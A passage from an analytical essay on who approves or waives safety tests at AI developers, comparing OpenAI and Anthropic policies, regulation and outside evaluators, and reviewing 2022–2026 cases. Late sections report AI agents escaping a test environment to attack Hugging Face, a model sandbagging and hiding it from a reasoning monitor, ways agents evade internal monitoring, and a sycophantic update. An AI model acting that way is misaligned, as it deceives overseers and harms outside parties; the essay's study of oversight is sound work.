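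This ability could save a lot of money. In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, specialists objected to 100, and two of those objections would each have prevented an accident. Suppose each delay costs $4 million, each accident costs $500 million, and an executive correctly dismisses 70% of the 98 objections that would have prevented nothing. That saves about $274 million compared with accepting every objection. Each percentage point in the chance of wrongly dismissing a sound objection adds $10 million to the expected cost of the two accidents. The executive saves money overall as long as that chance stays below about 27%.

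It is not known whether real executives stay below 27%. Those who gain from the launch have a reason to judge objections weak, and the sound objections may be the hardest to recognise, since they tend to concern faults nobody has seen before. OceanGate's chief executive dismissed sound safety objections, and five people later died in the company's submersible.

The reply is much stronger for decisions to add tests than for decisions to waive them. If an executive wrongly doubts a safety argument and orders another test, the company loses some time and money. Wrongly dismissing an objection can do far more damage. Instead of dismissing it alone, the executive could send it to a second specialist from outside the project. At the earlier estimate of $570,000 for a three-day review, reviewing all 100 objections would cost $57 million. If the outside specialists were as good as the executive at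 recognising empty objections, the company would still save about $217 million, and no reviewer would lose a bonus when the launch slipped.

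## Who signs under AI developers' written rules

AI developers publish their safety policies, so each policy can be applied to the invented dispute over the pathogen test. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's includes a waiver procedure like NASA's. To release the model without the full test, the head of product would need someone to rule that the policy doesn't cover the model, that the existing evidence is enough, or that the company should go ahead anyway. The same person doesn't always have the authority to make all three rulings.

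### OpenAI's chief executive decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European rules but refers readers to Appendix B of the older document for details of how it decides on releases. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

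The framework divides tests into two kinds. Every model it covers must go through automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", before release. "Deep dives" are slower studies, such as laboratory trials or sessions in which experts try to get harmful help from the model. A model gets a deep dive if the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, thinks it needs more evidence. A three-week test led by a virologist would probably be a deep dive. If the automated scores were low, the group could conclude that the model lacked the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. The virologist's test would then not take place, even though nobody had waived it.

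The group can't insist on the full test. It makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. That person accepts any residual risk and decides whether to release the model. They also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster".

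So the group advises the chief executive, who makes the decision. The test lead may be further from that decision, since the virologist's findings reach the chief executive through a group that need not include anyone who knows virology, though it may ask outside experts for an opinion. The framework's wording also doesn't limit whom the chief executive may designate, so the delegate could be the head of product.

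The ban on filibustering has a reasonable purpose, which is to stop a group from gaining an unintended veto over a release by never finishing its review. But a deadline for the group's advice would solve that problem without letting leadership proceed before hearing any advice.

OpenAI's board may reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could also require safeguards, including halting a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and doesn't work for OpenAI's management, so he comes closer than anyone else in the process to being a competent and independent signer. To stop the invented launch, though, he would have to find out within ten days that the test was unfinished.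 The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", which doesn't necessarily include notice of each disputed test.

These rights may soon change. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after finding that a coming model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety reviews at each stage of a model's life and said staff "may" take the conclusions to the advisory group. If "may" means this step is optional, the group would see fewer cases than under the 2025 text, where it reviews every release in scope.

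### The ruling on coverage

The Safety Advisory Group advises on releases, but it has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. That authority probably matters more for skipped tests than its advice does. A release decision comes with a file of results, and anyone who reads it can see what is missing, but there may be no file for a model the framework doesn't cover.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, but it covers updates to existing models only in some cases, such as when an update brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The head of product could therefore call the new model an update, and the test lead could hardly prove an unexpected increase without running the test.

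A quick automated check can identify which updates need a full test, if it is good enough. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 updates and 50 of them bring a large jump in dangerous capability. A check that catches 80% of the jumps lets ten of those updates out without a full test, and one that catches 40% lets out thirty. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a group with the final say on which updates get full tests should spend some of its time making sure the quick check works well, because the group will never review most updates individually.

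The rule applies only once someone notices a doubt. If the product team is sure that its model is a minor update, the framework doesn't specify who should refer the question to the group. It is also unclear whether leadership's general right to decide without the group extends to this question. I think the specific rule on coverage overrides the general one, but a chief executive under time pressure might read it the other way.

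A model that the advisory group has excluded from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could still need automated tests under the company's Frontier Governance Framework, because the two documents differ in scope. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and it follows legal definitions that depend partly on how much computing power went into the model.

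### Releasing the model as if it had failed

The head of product can also skip the test and assume the model is dangerous. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. Similarly, Anthropic has committed to keeping a standing set of protections for biology, including filters that block dangerous requests.

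This is a sensible compromise in many cases. The model ships on day ten with the safeguards it would have needed if the test had gone badly, though the filters refuse some customers' legitimate biology questions. The compromise works only for a danger the developer already knows how to contain. OpenAI's framework has two danger levels, "High" and "Critical", and sets out safeguards only for "High". If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level. A developer that assumes its model is at "High" still needs evidence that it hasn't reached "Critical", and the pathogen test might be the best evidence available.

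### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) doesn't require a pathogen test of any particular length. The company moved away from fixed lists of tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with its evidence and reasoning. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model.

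The test lead at Anthropic therefore couldn't point to a rule that requires three weeks of testing. The argument would be over whether the case for release is good enough without the test. In-house experts draft the risk report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about any release that depends on it. Because the hypothetical launch might well fall between two reports, the officer's separate duty to approve relevant releases could matter more than the report.

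Anthropic's policy has no rule for what happens if its two signers disagree. The natural reading is that both must agree, so each has a veto. NASA also requires two signatures, but its safety official and manager answer different questions. Anthropic's signers answer the same question, and neither would catch a mistake they both made.

The officer also interprets the policy. This presumably includes judging whether a new model is "significantly more capable", so the same person would help decide both whether the company must produce an analysis and whether that analysis is adequate.

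The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect most of its directors. Both receive the staff's criticisms along with the report, so the test lead's written objection can reach them even though the two people who decided rejected it. The policy doesn't explicitly let either body reverse the decision, although a board can ordinarily overrule a chief executive.

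The two signatures aren't enough when a comparison with a rival's model plays a major part in the decision to release. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This would apply if, for example, the head of product argued that a rival's model already gives the same help with pathogens, so releasing this one adds little risk. The rule is a good one, because every developer can make this argument about every other, and the total risk can grow while each company truthfully describes its own share as small. Someone must still judge what counts as a major part, and that looks like another of the officer's judgement calls.

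### Whether the officer is independent

The policy does little to make the Responsible Scaling Officer independent of the people who gain from a release. It doesn't specify who appoints the officer, sets their pay or may dismiss them. NASA's rules, by contrast, require funding from outside the project.

Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan in 2024. He probably still has it, since *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the chief science officer, Kaplan's title, among those who can block big advances. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), he and other senior technical leaders oversee the development of the company's main models, so he would be judging his own work.

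He is also one of the seven co-founders who together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. He can therefore refuse a release without much fear of dismissal, a security that OceanGate's director of engineering lacked. But he gains from the release, so he fails the test of independence for a different reason. A salaried officer without shares would have less reason to approve a release, but would have more to fear from refusing one unless someone other than the chief executive controlled the appointment. The trust would be an obvious candidate to control it.

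Anthropic protects people who report breaches better than it protects the person who decides. Staff may report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports. In March 2026 the company published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

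None of this helps a test lead who thinks the two signers have misjudged the evidence. The policy allows the signers to make that judgement, so there is no breach to report. NASA's formal dissent process covers this case. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the feedback that accompanies the risk report. At least 200 employees must also see the report without redactions, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Two hundred is just under 4% of the staff, based on a headcount of about 5,300 in September 2026, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes from the company's stock-market filing.

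The trustees are more independent than the officer, but most of them have less expertise in the subject. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as a global health leader. Another trustee is Ben Bernanke, an economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They can judge whether a commercial motive has influenced an argument, but they would need help with the virology. One way to get it is to request an outside review of a risk report, which the trust has been able to do since April 2026. The board's safety and risk committee includes Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist who runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines.

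The trust's independence has limits too. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive reporting to its president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced his work as a trustee, but barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove any doubt.

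### Changing the rule instead

A company that can't meet its own testing rule can rewrite the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval risked rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a respectable reason, and the evidence on short evaluations supports it, but a brief breach still led to a permanently looser rule.

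Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, made a much larger change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might. Even so, a test lead who has been relying on the old text to win an argument loses that support.

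The two companies differ in who may make such changes. At OpenAI the advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides, as with releases, so a chief executive who wanted to skip a test could also amend the rule that requires it. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. This process is a real obstacle to changing a rule ten days before a launch, but less of one over a longer period, since Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of those changes tightened the policy, including the one that let the trust ask for outside reviews.

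### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks in 2025 that cover similar dangers, mostly with less detail about who decides. The entries for those four describe the 2025 texts, and some details have probably changed since, given how often Anthropic revises its own policy.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides on release | Who can veto or reverse | How dissent travels |
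|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board may reverse; its safety committee may halt a release | Reports of suspected violations; staff may request a summary of the group's advice |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Each signer, in effect; board and trust when the case rests on competitors' risks | Staff criticism goes to the board and trust; anonymous reports of breaches |
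| Google DeepMind | Teams that test the model and write the safety case | Internal governance bodies, such as its safety councils | The same bodies, by rejecting the safety case | No special route set out |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not set out | No special route set out |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Not set out | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
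| xAI | "Risk owners" answer for particular risks | Not clearly named | Not set out | Protected reports to government agencies about imminent threats |

At Microsoft, an executive responsible for AI governance would settle the hypothetical dispute after considering a written case that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. That executive should at least be somewhat removed from the product's sales targets. At Google DeepMind, the dispute would go to a committee, which might include both specialists and people who want the launch. Committees are harder to pressure than individuals but also harder to hold responsible. Meta's leadership team may ask for more testing before approving a model, so the test lead could win there, but only by persuading the leaders.

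None of the six policies gives a veto to a specialist whose pay and promotion are handled separately from the product team, as NASA does with its technical authorities. Anthropic's officer has something like a veto but lacks that separation. OpenAI's safety committee is more separate, but it is part-time and ranks well above the people running the test.

### What the law asks for

Among the legal rules, the European Union's Code of Practice goes furthest in dividing up these jobs. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

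Under the safety chapter, companies should assign four responsibilities. A board or board committee oversees how the company handles serious risks. Senior executives, such as the heads of research and product, "own" the risks. Another executive, who must not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the process. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the system works. Under the code, staff who assess risks should also have enough independence and the right incentives.

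Under the code, the head of product in the invented case may own the pathogen risk but can't also be the executive who monitors it. This separation is useful and resembles Fama and Jensen's distinction between proposing and ratifying. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the code doesn't give the monitoring executive a veto over the owner.

Some reorganisations need a closer look under this rule. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. OpenAI's chief research officer argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in product decisions, which is a real advantage. The change doesn't necessarily conflict with the code, since OpenAI could give the monitoring role to someone else. For Europe, the Frontier Governance Framework assigns oversight to the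 board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is at some distance from the people who would argue about a launch date.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses risk assessments in deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance ensures that it does so. The law lets the company choose who signs. It also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, Business Standard reports.

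In the earlier test-value example, the pathogen test cost $4 million, so even if a fine for one violation were certain, paying it would be cheaper than running the test. Bad publicity and lawsuits might well cost more than the fine. The law could also inadvertently encourage companies that take legal advice to write vaguer rules, which leave more to the judgment of whoever signs. A developer that skips a three-week test has broken its framework if it promised that test, but probably hasn't if it promised only "appropriate evaluations".

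New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It too leaves the final sign-off to the company.

In September 2026 developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Those standards could say who may waive a test. Leaving that out would be a missed opportunity, because a company could meet a requirement to have a safety team with one that reports to the head of product.

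### Evaluators who may publish and people who may stop a release

Outsiders have gained access to developers much faster than power over releases. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

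Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see almost everything and, apart from confidential details, may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

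This requirement may soon apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. In an amended stock-market filing that month, the company declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models. It is unclear whether that makes any present model highly capable, and the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

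METR had already reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is enough to find a weak argument, and an unfinished test would be harder to hide from such a reviewer than from the public.

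The outside reviews may come too late to affect a release. After the chief executive and the officer approve a report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust, and within a week of that to its outside reviewers, who then have 30 days to comment. If the company released the pathogen model on approval, their criticism could arrive a month into its use. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report, which would help only if the company also delayed the release until those reviews were done.

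Evaluators embedded in the company can find out sooner. One might hear on day four that the test won't finish and raise it with the chief executive while there is still time. The prospect of a critical report may persuade a company that cares about its reputation. But the evaluator has no right to hold the release, and may have to negotiate redactions before telling anyone outside.

Only the company's signers, its board and, in some circumstances, a government can stop a release. In 2026 the US government used export controls to temporarily bar Anthropic from selling its two most advanced models to foreigners, Business Standard reports. Those controls exist for national security and would be a clumsy way to make a company complete a missed pathogen test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading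 companies and let the government block risky training. If Congress passed something like it, a regulator could demand the missing result. For now, an embedded evaluator who objects on day four must persuade someone inside the company to move the launch date.

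## Disputed tests at AI developers, 2022 to 2026

Published policies describe how a company should settle a dispute over a safety test, but outsiders know how AI developers have actually settled one in only a handful of cases, most of them at OpenAI. Some accounts come from sworn testimony or from the companies, and others from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nobody has examined any of these cases as thoroughly as the Rogers Commission examined the Challenger accident.

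### Going around the review board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose job was to review new models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some results came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and the board had not reviewed the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described Microsoft's test in India to Kevin Roose (2024) for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared he confirmed that it had, and that the board had not approved it until later. Microsoft's admission is better evidence than Kokotajlo's account, because he had heard about the missing approval from other people. Nobody has publicly named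 the person at Microsoft who let the test go ahead.

Approval is a weaker check when it comes after a product is already in use. To refuse at that point, reviewers have to accuse a partner of breaking the rules, and a few weeks without incident look like evidence that the product is safe.

OpenAI's directors also found out late about the Indian release. Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) reports that an employee told one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved one. The Indian release was among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's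 *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

That lawsuit, which came to trial in 2026, produced the clearest account of someone trying to skip a review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified by video and under oath. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she said Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Both that article and *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) report that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth.

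Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) reports her testimony that Kwon's account differed from Altman's. She sent the model to the board anyway. A year earlier, Hagey had described what seems to be the same episode, based on screenshots of workplace messages, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

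Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility. His reported reply, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*), doesn't address the exemption. Murati now runs a rival company, as does Musk, who brought the case. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but it can't show whether he lied or had misunderstood somebody.

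Claiming that a model is exempt from review has the same effect as waiving the review, but nobody has to sign off on it. The person who would have sent the model for review doesn't send it, because the rule supposedly never applied. The board can't object, since it doesn't know there was anything to review, and there is no decision on file for anyone to reverse. If the model later causes harm, the executive can say the lawyers cleared it, the lawyers can say nobody asked them, and the person who skipped the review can say she trusted the executive.

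Leaving the question to lawyers is also odd. They can interpret the rule, but whether a cheaper version of a model behaves differently enough to need a review is a technical question, the kind the board existed to judge. A company could require anyone who claims an exemption to send the board the ruling in writing, signed by the person who made it. That would take a few minutes, and a mistaken claim would usually fail at once because the person said to have made the ruling would refuse to sign.

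Murati, a technically competent executive responsible for the product, protected the review. That counts in favour of such executives, although she did it by asking a lawyer a question, which required no technical training.

### Short tests and uneasy testers

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the closest real case to the invented pathogen dispute. OpenAI's leaders had set the date, and safety staff had about a week to test for catastrophic risks. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski (2024) quote an anonymous employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." The article also includes an anonymous complaint that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Another employee, who was familiar with the testing, said that staff had been able to finish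 the tests in a week but that this was not a good way to do them. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The employees therefore disagreed mainly about whether what happened was acceptable. On either account the tests took place, so nobody needed a waiver. No evidence has emerged that the tests missed a dangerous capability in GPT-4o.

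A year later, Cristina Criddle (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers were getting days for work that had taken months on GPT-4. She cited eight people familiar with the tests, most of them anonymous. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Both sides may be right, because automation makes it much quicker to repeat an existing test but does less to find a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

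In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns alone, but launched it because of the favourable user data. It began to withdraw the update within days and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

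The user data was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different kind of measurement, but it was imprecise. The testers were more worried about changes in tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for flattery that anyone could have insisted on. The testers' position was similar to Boisjoly's when he couldn't put a number on his concern.

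OpenAI doesn't name the person who made the decision, but its account is still unusually useful because a company has little reason to invent an error of its own. OpenAI later changed its rule, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user data look good. This gives a tester with concerns more influence but not a veto, because someone else decides whether they are serious enough to block the launch. The damage was easier to undo than in most safety cases, since OpenAI could switch back to the old version in about a day.

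### Warnings about the tests themselves

In 2026 a dispute at OpenAI concerned protections around the tests, not whether to run them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), republished from The New York Times, describes emails in which two employees told top executives they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a longer version in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new security measures followed.

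Months later, in July 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Models that are good at hacking need testing, but their skill also makes the test dangerous, so rushing it can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

The reporters saw some of the messages, so the account does not rest on recollection alone. They did not name the executives who replied. Employees told them that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. This does not show that either Brockman or Stuckey answered the emails. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the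 company takes reports about security seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

OpenAI's own documents support the employees on the main technical point. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The evaluator METR tested the monitoring system with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could escape notice. It also found that when its work began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on the most advanced of those runs, so the two accounts don't quite agree.

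Better protection would probably have helped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the attack, the company tested the safeguards it already used for paying customers and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. It had not applied them to the tests. Those safeguards may not be what the two employees had asked for, but the finding makes it hard to dismiss their warning as excessive caution.

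The strongest argument for the executives is cost. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing bill for the work it monitors. Before July 2026, an executive might reasonably have doubted that monitoring every test was worth the cost. But according to the employees, the executives responded by citing the release date, not an estimate of the risk.

### The August pause and the model OpenAI held back

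The opposite happened at OpenAI later that summer. The company's documents give a more complicated timeline than some press accounts, which combine the events into a single story in which OpenAI rated a model called Astra as dangerous and then paused its training.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some research work after the attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra |
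| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 28 September | Announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The large run therefore stopped before OpenAI had settled on the rating and restarted four days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the first announcement to several days of test results and to expert assessments. OpenAI acted because nobody could show that Astra wasn't dangerous, so the experts did not have to prove that it was. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe the night before its launch.

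A rule written in advance also helped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The other reason for the slowdown was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's publication of 18 August gives both reasons, although company representatives told Fortune (2026) and other reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically. A skeptic could say that OpenAI paused only after its agents had attacked somebody, and the timing also fits that reading.

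OpenAI's documents don't establish who ordered the pause. The announcements of August and early September use "we" throughout, as does Altman's post about the pause, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reproduces. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which summarises a report in The Information, says that the safety team had begun reporting that spring to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the security team to Brockman. Chen, Brockman or Altman could have made the decision, or several people could have made it together.

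The record is clearer for Astra's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the written policy, but the card doesn't name the leaders or say whether the group had reservations.

When Astra came out, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had not finished testing whether the model could evade monitoring of its written reasoning. The institute had limited time and could not complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, so it was less sure how the model might get around monitors in practice. OpenAI's framework does not require these tests before release, so nobody had to waive them. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the gap, although it doesn't explain in the card why the release could not wait for the remaining tests.

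In OpenAI's own tests, researchers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that read its reasoning caught under 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of the previous model's. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall. Still, the unfinished work mattered because a signer who relies on test scores needs to know that the model could lower its score without anyone noticing.

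For biological risks, OpenAI treated Astra as if it had failed. The model exceeded the warning threshold on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, so the company applied its "High" safeguards as a precaution, noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. It then used four other tests to decide that Astra had not reached "Critical" in biology. Three of these were new, with preliminary thresholds based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. This gave specialists influence over the thresholds before any particular score was at stake.

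Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. This is an allegation, not a regulator's finding. If it is right, OpenAI failed to publish the assessments but may still have run all the tests.

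In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The New York Times attributed the decision to concerns from OpenAI's own researchers, so in this case the specialists prevailed. But the week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. A company under that much scrutiny has unusual reasons to listen to its researchers, and the same objection might have failed when there was less scrutiny.

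OpenAI's August publication includes a small change that bears on this dispute. When the monitoring system raises its highest alarm, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This lets specialists stop work without first persuading an executive, and makes stopping the default. The change applies to training and testing, but not to the decision to release a model.

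### METR's reading of Anthropic's risk report

The dispute at Anthropic is over whether a published report had enough evidence behind it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Under Anthropic's two-signature rule, the approvers would have been Dario Amodei and, most likely, Jared Kaplan, both trained scientists.

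METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

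Someone can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, and that a sound model always passes. A clean result lowers that chance to about 3.6% if the tests catch 30% of misaligned models, and to about 0.5% if they catch 90%. With the weaker tests, the model is still probably safe, but that was almost as likely before testing.

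METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long, because a model that is safe because it can't do much becomes less safe as it improves. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that the August report had understated this acceleration.

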